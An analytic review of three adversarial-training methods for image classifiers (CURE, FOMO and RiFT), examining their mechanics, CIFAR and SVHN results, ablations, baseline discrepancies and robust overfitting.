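Momentum has the larger immediate effect. With CURE's learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, a gradient of 0.2 moves a weight by 0.02 in the same step. Even if the mask freezes the weight from then on, momentum moves it another 0.018 in the next step and about 0.18 over all later steps, which is nine tenths of the gradient's total effect.

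Weight decay matters over a longer period because it shrinks even a weight whose gradient is always masked, so whatever that weight had learned from clean images would soon fade. Gowda and colleagues give a weight decay of 0.005. At a learning rate of 0.1, this would halve such a weight in about 130 steps, a third of one pass through CIFAR-10. The example settings released with the code use 0.0007, which would take about two and a half passes.

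Momentum and weight decay move parameters even when their gradient is zero, as a programmer learned in the forum discussion *Problem with zeroing gradients* after noticing that supposedly frozen weights kept changing. In another discussion, *Updating Selected parameters in each epoch*, the recommended fix is to restore the frozen values after each update. The algorithm that Gowda and colleagues printed sets the low-scoring gradients to zero and then updates the parameters, without restoring the frozen values.

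As written, CURE filters small gradients out of the running total but doesn't hold any weight at its clean-trained value. Even if each step completely froze the low-scoring weights, a weight would have to score low at nearly all of the roughly 78,000 steps to finish training unchanged.

### Results on clean and attacked images

Gowda and colleagues compare CURE with several methods that update every weight. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) uses milder attacks. LAS-AT uses a second network to choose the attacks. *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduces squeeze training, which looks for the most harmful and most helpful changes to each image within the attack limit, and penalises the difference between the network's outputs for the two. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results as printed in the CURE paper.

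| Method | ResNet-18: clean | ResNet-18: AutoAttack | WideResNet: clean | WideResNet: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.78% | 44.63% | 85.17% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 82.41% | 48.37% | 84.73% | 52.95% |
| FAT | 87.72% | 43.14% | 86.60% | 47.48% |
| Squeeze training | 83.10% | 50.50% | 84.92% | 53.54% |
| LAS-AT | 82.39% | 49.94% | 85.24% | 53.58% |
| CURE | 86.76% | 49.69% | 87.05% | 52.10% |

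CURE's result on ResNet-18 is strong. Squeeze training is 0.8 points more robust than CURE but 3.7 points less accurate on clean images. FAT is one point more accurate than CURE on clean images but 6.6 points less robust.

The case for CURE is weaker on the WideResNet, where its clean accuracy is 2.3 points higher than that of TRADES but its robust accuracy is 0.9 points lower. That is still a better trade-off than Zhang and colleagues got by adjusting the penalty in TRADES, which raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered robust accuracy by 3.5, although they used a different network and attack. ACT, which trains two networks together, reached 87.10% clean accuracy, slightly above CURE, but was less accurate under PGD.

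CURE also improved results on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 60.72%, against 57.94% for TRADES, and AutoAttack accuracy was 25.12%, against 24.71%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, clean accuracy was 92.77%, against 90.20%, and accuracy under PGD-20 was 61.56%, against 54.49%. Unfortunately, Gowda and colleagues don't report AutoAttack results for SVHN, where the gain in robustness is largest.

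CURE does better under PGD than under AutoAttack. On the WideResNet, it beat TRADES by 1.5 points under PGD-20 but trailed it by 0.9 points under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own work when the training attack maximised one loss and the weight update minimised another. PGD-20 accuracy rose, but accuracy under stronger attacks fell.

CURE may have such a mismatch. In the main description, the attack maximises the difference between the network's answers on clean and attacked inputs. In the printed algorithm, it maximises the classification loss plus a multiple of that difference. Neither version includes the slow copy's penalty, which is part of the loss that the weights then minimise. This is only a possible explanation, but it is a good reason to rely more on the AutoAttack figures.

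### The Natural-Robustness Ratio

To rank methods with a single number, Gowda and colleagues introduced the Natural-Robustness Ratio (NRR). Despite its name, it is the harmonic mean of clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R:

$$\mathrm{NRR} = \frac{2CR}{C+R}$$

CURE's 86.76% clean accuracy and 49.69% AutoAttack accuracy on ResNet-18 give an NRR of 63.19, the highest in the comparison.

CURE's ranking depends on the attack used to measure robust accuracy. In the main table, the formula uses robust accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W), which is designed to raise a wrong class's score above the correct one's. CURE then leads on the WideResNet with 67.60, ahead of LAS-AT with 67.19. With AutoAttack, CURE scores 65.19, behind LAS-AT (65.79) and squeeze training (65.67) and almost level with TRADES (65.17).

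The formula also gives more weight to the lower of the two accuracies. When clean accuracy is 85% and robust accuracy is 50%, one extra point of robust accuracy raises the NRR as much as nearly three points of clean accuracy. Someone who cares mostly about accuracy on ordinary photographs might reasonably prefer a network with a lower NRR.

A different balance between the two goals can also raise the NRR, even if the method is no better. For example, Zhang and colleagues' TRADES networks have an NRR of 41.1 with a weak penalty and 62.5 with a strong one.

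### The mask and the slow copy on their own

Gowda and colleagues tested the two parts of CURE separately on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The table also includes their result for TRADES starting from clean-trained weights, which comes from another part of the paper and has no AutoAttack figure.

| Version | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 82.41% | 52.76% | 50.43% | 48.37% |
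| TRADES from clean-trained weights | 80.90% | 50.84% | 49.04% | – |
| Mask alone | 81.27% | 53.20% | 51.33% | 49.06% |
| Slow copy alone | 83.28% | 51.57% | 50.96% | 47.35% |
| Both | 86.76% | 54.90% | 52.48% | 49.69% |

Compared with using neither part, the mask alone raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.7 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.1, so on these figures it did not protect clean accuracy. The slow copy alone raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 1.0.

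However, the "neither" row repeats the TRADES result from the main comparison rather than showing CURE with both parts switched off. Its clean, PGD-20 and C&W figures match those Li and colleagues had published to two decimal places. They trained from random weights for 120 passes, with a weight decay of 0.0005 and a TRADES penalty weight of 6, then kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-20 accuracy and averaged seven runs. CURE starts from clean-trained weights and trains for 200 passes with ten times the weight decay, and the penalty in its printed loss has a weight of 1.

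The penalty weight alone could matter a lot, since a lower weight usually raises clean accuracy. The masked network did not have higher clean accuracy, which is odd if it trained with a weight of 1, so the program may use a larger value than the formula shows.

The AutoAttack figure in the "neither" row is also doubtful. The row gives 48.37%, but Li and colleagues reported 49.37% for that network, and the difference seems most likely to be a copying error. If the higher figure is correct, the mask alone made the network slightly worse on both measures.

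TRADES started from clean-trained weights is probably a fairer baseline, because CURE starts from them too. Against this baseline, the mask alone raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points and accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.4, while the slow copy alone raised them by 2.4 and 0.7. The mask no longer looks harmful, but it still improves robustness much more than clean accuracy.

The large gain in clean accuracy appears only when the two parts are used together. If their effects added up, the clean-trained baseline would rise from 80.90% to about 83.7%, but CURE reached 86.76%. Gowda and colleagues attribute this to synergy but don't explain how it would work. The mask may slow the network's drift from its clean-trained state, which would make the predictions passed back from the slow copy more accurate on clean data. They may also have tuned the settings for the full method and left them unchanged when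 they removed a part, which would put the partial versions at a disadvantage. They don't report the spread between runs, which makes it harder to tell a real interaction from noise.

### Freezing more weights, or different ones

The mask appears to help more in another set of experiments. With the slow copy in place, raising p from 10 to 30 was a good tradeoff, increasing clean accuracy from 85.15% to 86.76% while lowering robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 55.65% to 54.92%.

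The version with the slow copy alone is the same method with p set to zero, so it can extend the series:

| Share of weights frozen at each step | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.28% | 51.57% |
| 10% | 85.15% | 55.65% |
| 30% | 86.76% | 54.92% |

Clean accuracy rises steadily, as expected if selective updating works as hypothesized. But the first change in PGD-20 accuracy is hard to believe. It rose by four points when the lowest-scoring 10% of weights were frozen, although under the same bell-curve assumption those weights would account for less than 1% of the movement in a training step. Either the score identifies weights whose updates are unusually harmful, or something else differed between the two runs.

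Changing α is in some ways a better test, because it affects which weights the mask freezes but not how many. When Gowda and colleagues raised α from 0.1 to 0.5, clean accuracy rose from 86.76% to 88.52% and PGD-20 accuracy fell from 54.92% to 53.67%, which suggests that the choice of weights matters.

A higher α raises the scores of weights with large clean gradients, so the mask is less likely to freeze them. Clean accuracy improved when the weights most relevant to clean images were freer to change. This is consistent with a benefit from continuing to train those weights on clean images, and is the opposite of what one would expect if the mask worked by protecting clean knowledge.

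Two further tests would help to separate these explanations, but Gowda and colleagues report neither. One would freeze a random 30% of the weights at each step, and the other would freeze the highest-scoring 30%.

### How much depends on clean pretraining

Gowda and colleagues also tried to reduce CURE's compute by replacing the full clean pretraining with a short warm-up on clean images. The warm-up and adversarial training together take the same number of passes as adversarial training normally does. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 86.76% to 83.51% and AutoAttack accuracy from 49.69% to 48.50%. The drop of "only 1%" that they report is in the NRR, which reflects little of the loss in clean accuracy.

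CURE's clean accuracy is 4.4 points higher than that of TRADES trained from random weights, but the lead shrinks to 1.1 points without full pretraining. This is some of the best evidence that CURE retains something from clean training. Pretraining did not help TRADES, which scored 80.90% from clean-trained weights and 82.41% from random ones, so the extra training alone doesn't explain CURE's gain. Either the mask or the slow copy could be responsible, but the slow copy seems more likely because it can hold clean-trained weights for dozens of passes.

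The pretrained baselines may be weaker than they should be. Plain adversarial training had slightly higher clean accuracy but much lower robust accuracy when it started from clean-trained weights, which is typical of robust overfitting. If Gowda and colleagues used the final checkpoints of these pretrained networks, stopping training earlier might have brought their robust accuracy much closer to CURE's.

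They also trained all three methods on larger networks, using the settings they had chosen for ResNet-18. On ResNet-50, CURE reached 74.58% accuracy on clean images and 43.85% under PGD-20, while TRADES reached 73.06% and 40.33%. The gains were similar on ResNet-101. It is reassuring that CURE also does better when one group trains every network. But these larger networks were about 12 points less accurate on clean images than CURE's ResNet-18, so the settings did not suit them.

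### Errors in the published baselines

Gowda and colleagues took their baseline figures from other papers, and several don't match the originals. For plain adversarial training on the WideResNet, the main table gives an AutoAttack accuracy of 44.04%, while the table on robust overfitting gives 53.42% at the best checkpoint.

Croce and Hein's evaluation reports 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network, which had 87.14% clean accuracy, and 53.42% for Rice and colleagues' network, which had 85.34%. The main table pairs the lower figure with 85.17% clean accuracy and 55.08% under PGD-20. An 11-point drop from PGD to AutoAttack would be surprising for plain adversarial training, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth. If so, plain adversarial training was more robust than CURE on this network, and CURE's advantage was about two points of clean accuracy.

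The AutoAttack figure for plain adversarial training on ResNet-18 is too low, at 44.63% instead of the 47.63% that Li and colleagues reported. The PGD-20 figure on CIFAR-100 is also too low, at 26.66% instead of 28.66%. Two other discrepancies make CURE look worse. One of the SVHN baselines is two points higher than in Li and colleagues' paper, and Gowda and colleagues print an NRR of 65.04 for CURE on ResNet-18 under C&W, when their own accuracies give 65.40.

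CURE's best result largely holds after these corrections. Its ResNet-18 is 4.4 percentage points more accurate than Li and colleagues' TRADES network on clean images and 0.3 points more accurate under AutoAttack.

### Robust overfitting

CURE's robust accuracy did not fall during long training. Gowda and colleagues compared each method's best checkpoint with its last one, using PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.21% to 42.46% with plain adversarial training and from 49.03% to 46.80% with TRADES. CURE had 50.23% at both points, with 86.54% clean accuracy. Its final robust accuracy was the highest in the comparison, although a data-augmentation method came close with 49.99%.

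On the WideResNet, CURE again ended training at its best, with 87.05% clean accuracy and 52.10% under AutoAttack. The same augmentation method overfit, and its robustness fell from 55.83% to 54.01%, but it still ended ahead of CURE on both robustness and clean accuracy (89.12%).

It isn't clear that the mask prevents the overfitting. It plausibly could, because the earlier block-freezing experiments showed that updating only some blocks can keep robust accuracy stable. But a method in the same comparison that combines weight averaging with training on another network's softened predictions lost only 0.15 points on PreActResNet-18, and CURE's slow copy uses both ideas in some form. CURE's heavier weight decay might also contribute. Gowda and colleagues did not track overfitting for the mask and the slow copy separately.

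It is also unclear whether the learning rate drops during CURE's training. Robust overfitting usually begins soon after the first drop, so a run with a constant rate would lack this trigger. The example settings that Gowda and colleagues released list the scheduler as "None", which may mean the rate is constant, but they also include a decay ratio of 0.1.

### Attempts to build on CURE

No independent replication of CURE seems to have appeared. Anyone attempting one would have to choose between the paper's settings, 200 passes and a weight decay of 0.005, and those in the released example, 120 passes and 0.0007. The example command also turns on an unexplained option called "reinit". If this option resets any of the clean-trained weights before adversarial training, CURE would have fewer of them to conserve.

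Later work still selects weights during training but has not settled on CURE's method. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT* (2025) returns to selecting whole layers. It identifies the layers that mainly learn non-robust features, fine-tunes only those, and revises the selection as training changes the network. It proposes a new criterion on the grounds that methods for identifying the essential parameters "remain inadequately addressed".

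## FOMO: resetting random weights and averaging what is relearned

CURE leaves the lowest-scoring weights out of each update. Ramkumar, Zonooz and Arani (2024), the last two of whom also worked on CURE, present a method that erases randomly chosen weights in *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization*. The method, Forget to Mitigate Overfitting (FOMO), almost eliminates robust overfitting, which is the fall in robust test accuracy when adversarial training goes on too long. Clean accuracy is about the same as with ordinary adversarial training.

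### The training cycle

FOMO starts from random weights, so the network has no earlier clean training to preserve. For the first 105 of 200 passes through the data, it trains on PGD attacks in the usual way. This warm-up ends shortly after the first learning rate cut, when robust overfitting usually begins.

From then on, the program interrupts training every five passes. It first averages the current weights into a slow copy of the network, called the stable model, with the same decay rate of 0.999 as in CURE. It then chooses 3.5% of the weights in the later layers at random and gives them new random values. For each of these layers l, the reset is

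$$\theta_l \leftarrow M_l \odot \theta_l + (1 - M_l) \odot \theta_{random}$$

A zero in this mask erases a weight rather than freezing it, as a zero in an update mask would. The share of weights erased is 5% for WideResNet-34-10, which has more capacity to memorise.

Between resets, every weight trains on attacked images, including the ones that kept their values. As in CURE's revision step, a consistency term in the loss penalises the network for disagreeing with its slow copy, the stable model. Ramkumar and colleagues never train the stable model directly or reset it, and it is the network they evaluate at the end.

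The printed algorithm updates the stable model only once per cycle, or 19 times in all. If the stable model starts with the weights from the end of the warm-up, those weights would still make up 98% of it after the last update. Such a model could hardly produce the large changes in accuracy that Ramkumar and colleagues report, so their code probably averages more often. If it averaged after every batch of 128 images, about 83% of the stable model would come from the latest five passes through the training data.

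Each reset erases only 3.5% of the later-layer weights, but if the program makes a new random choice each time, 19 resets erase about half of them at least once.

### What counts as forgetting

Ramkumar and colleagues define a forgetting step as any process that lowers robust accuracy on the training images but keeps it above that of a randomly initialised network. The network must also still carry some information about the training data (positive mutual information). A reset that lowers robust training accuracy from 70% to 50% would qualify, but changing many weights without lowering that accuracy would not.

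The definition closely follows one that Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022) based on ordinary training accuracy in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*. They proposed that damaging a network removes fragile, memorised information first, and that retraining then strengthens the features that are still useful. In a small digit classifier, resetting random weights reduced accuracy more on mislabelled training images than on correctly labelled ones, even when the network had learned both perfectly. Resetting weights at random can therefore still make a network forget some information more than other information.

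But resets don't always cause forgetting. Zhou and colleagues examined knowledge evolution, a method that repeatedly resets the same subset of weights in every layer. After the first round, training accuracy stayed near 100% after each reset. On a dataset of flower photographs, the method reached 63.25% test accuracy, compared with 66.89% for a network trained for as long without resets. Resetting whole later layers instead gave 70.87%.

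Ramkumar and colleagues selected the weights at random because this is "simple and efficient". They report no comparison with other rules, such as resetting the smallest weights or those with the lowest gradient saliency, so it isn't known whether another rule would work better.

### Why the resets spare the early layers

Ramkumar and colleagues reset weights only in the last two of the network's four blocks, for two reasons. Later layers have more capacity to memorise training images, while early layers tend to learn more general features. Early layers also seem to contribute more to robustness, a claim for which the paper cites Siddiqui and Breuel.

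They tested this by resetting half of the weights in one layer or block at a time. Resets in the early layers often reduced robust test accuracy and did not limit robust accuracy on the training images. Resets in the third and fourth blocks narrowed the gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy.

However, the blocks differ greatly in size. Zhou and colleagues count about 75% of a ResNet-18's weights in the fourth block and later, and only 6% before the third block. Resetting half of the fourth block erases far more weights than resetting half of an early one, which may be partly why it does more to prevent memorisation. Size doesn't explain why the smaller resets in early blocks hurt test accuracy, so the experiment still gives some reason to spare those blocks.

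Zhou and colleagues' experiments with ordinary training suggest that the layers that are not reset need to keep changing. When they froze the early layers and repeatedly reset and retrained the later ones, test accuracy did not improve significantly. When they froze most of the later layers at new random values in each round and kept training the early ones, accuracy improved substantially. The benefit came from refining the early layers as the later ones changed, and a mask that froze the early layers would prevent this.

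Ramkumar and colleagues also varied the share of weights erased from 3% to 50% and the length of each cycle from 1 to 25 passes. Small resets worked well with short cycles, but large resets needed longer cycles to give the network enough time to recover.

### Less overfitting, similar clean accuracy

The table shows the main CIFAR-10 results. AWP and KD+SWA do not use resets. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) trains the network to withstand harmful changes to its weights as well as its inputs. KD+SWA, by Chen and colleagues, trains the network to imitate two previously trained networks, one robust and one ordinary, and averages its weights over time.

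| Method | PreActResNet-18: clean | PreActResNet-18: PGD-20 | WideResNet: clean | WideResNet: PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, best checkpoint | 82.08% | 52.32% | 86.90% | 56.45% |
| Plain adversarial training, final | 83.98% | 44.44% | 86.38% | 48.16% |
| AWP, final | 81.56% | 54.73% | 86.27% | 58.76% |
| KD+SWA, final | 84.43% | 54.42% | 88.03% | 55.74% |
| FOMO, final | 82.51% | 56.46% | 87.08% | 59.23% |

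On PreActResNet-18, FOMO's final robust accuracy is 12 points higher than that of plain adversarial training. If plain training stops at its best checkpoint, the lead shrinks to 4.1 points, and FOMO is 0.4 points more accurate on clean images. In the same comparison on the WideResNet, FOMO gains 2.8 points in robust accuracy and 0.2 points in clean accuracy.

FOMO's robustness gain persists under AutoAttack. On PreActResNet-18, its last checkpoint reached 51.28% robust accuracy, compared with 47.72% for the best checkpoint of plain training and 42.60% for the last. FOMO's accuracy fell by only 0.09 points between its best and last checkpoints. It also memorised less, ending with 69% robust accuracy on the training images, compared with 92% for plain training.

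FOMO did not consistently improve clean accuracy. Compared with the final plainly trained network, it lost 1.5 points on PreActResNet-18, gained 0.7 on the WideResNet and lost 0.3 on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, it gained 3.8 points, but AWP gained 2.7 without resetting any weights.

KD+SWA had the highest final clean accuracy on both networks. On PreActResNet-18, it was 1.9 points more accurate than FOMO on clean images but 1.5 points less robust under AutoAttack. FOMO takes much less computation, since KD+SWA needs two other networks trained first. A pass through the data took 137.1 seconds with FOMO and 132.6 seconds with plain adversarial training.

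### How much comes from the averaged copy?

Ramkumar and colleagues added FOMO's parts one at a time and separately tested weight averaging without resets. The results below are for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and do not include clean accuracy for the partial versions.

| Version | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.72% | 42.60% |
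| Resets alone | 47.72% | 44.63% |
| Averaging alone | 49.92% | 43.82% |
| Resets and averaging | 50.89% | 49.30% |
| Resets, averaging and consistency loss (FOMO) | 51.37% | 51.28% |
| KD+SWA | 49.87% | 49.74% |

Resets alone slowed the decline, but the best checkpoint was exactly as accurate as in plain training, probably because it came from before the first reset. Averaging alone gave 2.2 of the 3.65 points that FOMO's best checkpoint gained over plain training, so someone who stops training early would get most of the benefit without erasing any weights.

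The resets matter more when training continues to the end. Averaging alone then gives 43.82%, and adding resets raises this to 49.30%, far more than the sum of their separate effects would give. The resets may keep the network from overfitting, so that the average is taken over less overfitted weights. This fits with *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), which found that averaged networks still overfit after the learning rate drops. But *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) suggests that the benefit of averaging may depend strongly on when it starts and how quickly the average changes, so better averaging settings might have narrowed the gap.

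KD+SWA also barely overfits, losing 0.13 points from its best checkpoint to its last, so resets aren't necessary to prevent robust overfitting. But KD+SWA combines averaging with distillation, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of either.

The most useful control would keep FOMO's averaging and consistency loss but omit the resets. Ramkumar and colleagues don't report one, but Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested something close to it in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*. From the first learning-rate cut, they penalised a ResNet-18 when its predictions on attacked images differed from those of an averaged copy on the clean versions. At the best checkpoint, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.96% to 50.75%, while clean accuracy went from 83.62% to 83.56%.

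That gain of 3.8 points is as large as FOMO's at its best checkpoint. Wang and Ding gained about as much with AMS, which trains the network to match the outputs of several earlier copies of itself. They treated forgetting as harmful and tried to prevent it, while FOMO causes it deliberately. But FOMO also trains the network to agree with earlier versions of itself, which probably explains much of the similarity in their gains.

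Zhang, Gao and colleagues also tested using the current network as its own teacher instead of the averaged copy. Averaging slightly improved robust accuracy but barely changed the gap between training and test robustness, so they credit the consistency loss with reducing overfitting. They don't report AutoAttack results for the end of training, where FOMO's resets seem to help most.

### Do old weights need to be preserved?

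FOMO suggests that a network need not keep the particular weights it has learned. Even though weights were repeatedly reset, clean accuracy on PreActResNet-18 was 0.7 points higher at the end of training than at the most robust checkpoint. The network could relearn what it had lost because all the training images were still available, which is usually not true in continual learning.

However, each FOMO reset keeps all the early-layer weights and at least 95% of the later ones, and the stable model retains a record of earlier versions that guides relearning. FOMO preserves the network's behaviour, much as output matching does, even though many individual weights are lost.

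FOMO also doesn't test whether keeping clean-trained weights would raise clean accuracy, because it never has any. Gowda and colleagues started CURE from such weights, and on PreActResNet-18 it was about four points more accurate than FOMO on clean images and one point less robust under AutoAttack. But CURE also includes a classification loss on clean images, so its higher clean accuracy may not come from its starting weights. A fairer test would start two runs from the same clean-trained network, then freeze a random set of weights in one and repeatedly reset the same set in the other.

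### Resetting in other kinds of training

In *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022) trained more than 15,000 image classifiers to find out when resets help ordinary training. One method periodically shrinks all the weights and adds a little randomness. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 83.8% to 88.8% when nothing else limited overfitting. But with well-tuned data augmentation, weight decay and learning rates, accuracy was 94.7% with resets and 95.0% without them.

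Resets still helped well-tuned networks when some training labels were wrong. Adversarial training may resemble this case. Dong and colleagues, whose work Zhang, Gao and colleagues discuss, attribute robust overfitting to networks memorising hard images whose labels act like noise. If so, resets might interrupt that memorisation even when they would not help ordinary training.

Results from resets within adversarial training are mixed. *Robustness through Cognitive Dissociation Mitigation in Contrastive Adversarial Training* (2022) tested resetting only the final linear classifier before each phase of training. Accuracy under PGD attack rose by 0.4 points with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and by 1.2 points with a limit of 16/255, while clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

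A later method by Pan, designed for single-step adversarial training, where catastrophic overfitting is a risk, resets every weight to its own running average instead of to a random value. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) had already proposed frequently replacing the network with an average during training, but Pan does so only when robust accuracy on validation images falls too far below its previous best. On CIFAR-10, the resets reduced the share of runs that collapsed from half to none, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%.

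The resets worked because the average still held robust weights from before the collapse. They failed with the simplest form of single-step training, in which the average drifted along with the network. Pulling the weights towards their average at every step also failed. At moderate strength, it destroyed training because it undid useful changes along with harmful ones.

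## RiFT: recovering clean accuracy by changing one layer after adversarial training

Robust Critical Fine-Tuning (RiFT) reverses the usual order by starting with an adversarially trained network and then training a single layer on clean images to recover some of the lost accuracy. The other weights stay frozen to preserve robustness. In *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used RiFT to raise the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 81.46% to 83.44%. Its accuracy under PGD-10, a ten-step attack, went from 53.63% to 53.65%.

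Shafahi and colleagues had already retrained the last layers of a robust network on clean images. RiFT adds a way to choose the layer.

### Scoring the layers

RiFT scores each layer by its module robust criticality (MRC), where "module" just means a layer. The score is the largest rise in robust loss that a limited change to the layer's weights can cause:

$$\mathrm{MRC}_i = \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2 \,\le\, \epsilon\lVert\theta_i\rVert_2} R(\theta + \Delta) - R(\theta)$$

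R is the network's loss under the worst permitted attack on its inputs, θ_i is the vector of weights in layer i, and Δ is a change to those weights alone. Zhu and colleagues set ε to 0.1, which limits the length of Δ to a tenth of the length of θ_i. For example, if a layer has just two weights, 3 and 4, its weight vector has length 5, so the change can have a length of up to 0.5.

Setting the limit relative to the size of the layer's weights makes the scores comparable across layers. In many networks, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the output unchanged. The doubled layer keeps the same score under the relative limit, but would look less critical under a fixed one.

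An exact calculation would need new attacks for every trial change to the weights. Zhu and colleagues use a cheaper approximation:

1. They attack the images once with PGD-10 and store the results.
2. They freeze every layer except the one they are scoring.
3. They move that layer's weights in the direction that raises the loss on the stored images (gradient ascent).
4. After each pass through the images, they shrink the total change if it exceeds the limit. In the example with two weights, a change of (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and would shrink to (0.3, 0.4).
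5. After ten passes, they record how far the loss has risen.

The printed algorithm adds the scaled-down change to the weights from the previous pass instead of to the original weights, which would let the total change exceed the limit. This may be only a misprint.

Scoring a network with n layers takes about as much computation as 5n ordinary training passes, or roughly 100 for a ResNet-18. That is less than a tenth of the computation used in the preceding adversarial training, which ran for 110 passes with a ten-step attack on every batch.

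The scores varied widely between layers. The least critical layer in the ResNet-18 was a convolution at the end of the second of the four blocks. It holds about 1.3% of the network's weights. The worst change the search found there raised the robust loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. In a layer of the fourth block, the worst change it found raised the loss by 12.94 and removed nearly all robust accuracy.

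This doesn't necessarily conflict with Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that the early layers matter most for robustness. They looked for layers that have to train on attacked images, while MRC measures how sensitive a network is to damage in a layer that has already trained on them.

### A theorem that follows from the definition

Zhu and colleagues prove that MRC limits the harm that fine-tuning can do. Suppose θ* is the set of weights with the lowest clean loss among all those that differ from θ only in layer i and stay within the limit. Then

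$$R(\theta^*) - R(\theta) \le \mathrm{MRC}_i$$

The bound follows from the definition of MRC, which is the largest rise in robust loss that any permitted change to the weights can cause. The move from θ to θ* is a permitted change, so it can't raise robust loss by more than MRC. The argument doesn't depend on clean training, so the bound would also hold for new weights picked at random within the limit.

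The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory. The stored attacks target the original weights, so a new attack on the changed network could raise the loss further, and the computed score will usually be too low. RiFT also doesn't keep its fine-tuning within the limit, because Zhu and colleagues consider the limit an empirical choice and think larger changes may do no harm.

The score describes the worst possible change to a layer, which fine-tuning on clean data doesn't search for, so a high score doesn't show that fine-tuning the layer will damage the network. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the highly critical layer in the fourth block, robust accuracy fell by 1.15 points, whereas the worst-case change had lowered it by 53 points.

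### Fine-tuning and interpolation

After choosing the layer with the lowest score, Zhu and colleagues freeze the other weights and train this layer on clean images for ten passes. The learning rate starts at 0.001, a hundredth of the initial rate in adversarial training, and falls by a factor of ten after five passes. They keep the version with the highest clean test accuracy.

They then mix the old and new weights:

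$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{AT} + \alpha\,\theta_{FT}$$

θ_AT are the adversarially trained weights and θ_FT the fine-tuned ones. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, setting α to 0.7 gives 0.57. Zhu and colleagues try values of α in steps of 0.05 and choose the one with the highest clean accuracy among those that lower robust accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. The chosen value usually lies between 0.6 and 0.9.

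This rule practically guarantees that RiFT preserves robustness under PGD-10, because α can always be reduced towards zero, and at zero the network is the original one. The amount of clean accuracy the network gained before it reached the limit is therefore much more informative than the fact that its robust accuracy didn't fall.

At small values of α, clean and robust accuracy both rose, robust accuracy by about 0.3 points. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence against Tsipras and colleagues' claim that accurate and robust classifiers need fundamentally different features, but the network may not have reached its best trade-off between clean and robust accuracy before the change.

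*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a similar pattern across 231 models and seven fine-tuning methods. Robustness and accuracy rose together within the first three passes, then robustness peaked and declined. The cause may be different, though, because RiFT adds no new weights. The models in the 2025 study were learning new tasks with some newly added, randomly initialised weights, and the early rise probably came from adapting these.

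### Gains across networks and training methods

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger networks and harder datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table shows clean accuracy before and after RiFT, averaged over three runs.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.46% → 83.44% | 57.10% → 58.74% | 49.10% → 50.61% |
| ResNet-34 | 84.23% → 85.41% | 58.67% → 60.88% | 50.96% → 52.54% |
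| WideResNet-34-10 | 87.41% → 87.89% | 62.35% → 64.56% | 52.78% → 55.31% |

Fine-tuning on clean data raised clean accuracy by 0.48 to 2.53 points, while PGD-10 accuracy changed by −0.02 to +0.10 points. Accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur and fog also rose, by 0.56 to 2.16 points.

Gaining two points of clean accuracy without losing PGD robustness is a good result. In Ramkumar and colleagues' experiments, continuing ordinary adversarial training past its most robust checkpoint raised clean accuracy by about as much, but greatly reduced robustness.

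It isn't clear why some networks gained more than others. According to the main text of the RiFT paper, the share of non-critical layers is larger for smaller networks and harder tasks, but according to the appendix, the opposite is true. The gains don't show which is right, because on harder datasets they shrank for ResNet-18 but grew for the WideResNet.

RiFT helped less after more advanced forms of adversarial training. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 0.33 points after TRADES, 0.37 after MART (which gives extra weight to images the network misclassifies) and 0.39 after AWP. On CIFAR-100, the respective gains were 0.34, 0.96 and 2.04 points.

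TRADES already trains on clean images, which may leave less clean accuracy for RiFT to recover. This can't be the full explanation, because when Zhu and colleagues combined TRADES with SCORE, RiFT still raised it by 1.45 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.80 on CIFAR-100.

### Does the choice of layer matter?

Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned other parts of the same ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images. All the runs start from the same robust network and differ in which weights can change, so this is close to the comparison that CURE lacks.

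| Layers tuned on clean images | Clean | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| All | 83.56% | 52.66% |
| Last layer | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| A highly critical layer | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| Least critical layer (RiFT) | 83.44% | 53.65% |
| Two least critical | 83.41% | 52.47% |
| Three least critical | 83.59% | 52.22% |
| Five least critical | 83.70% | 52.35% |

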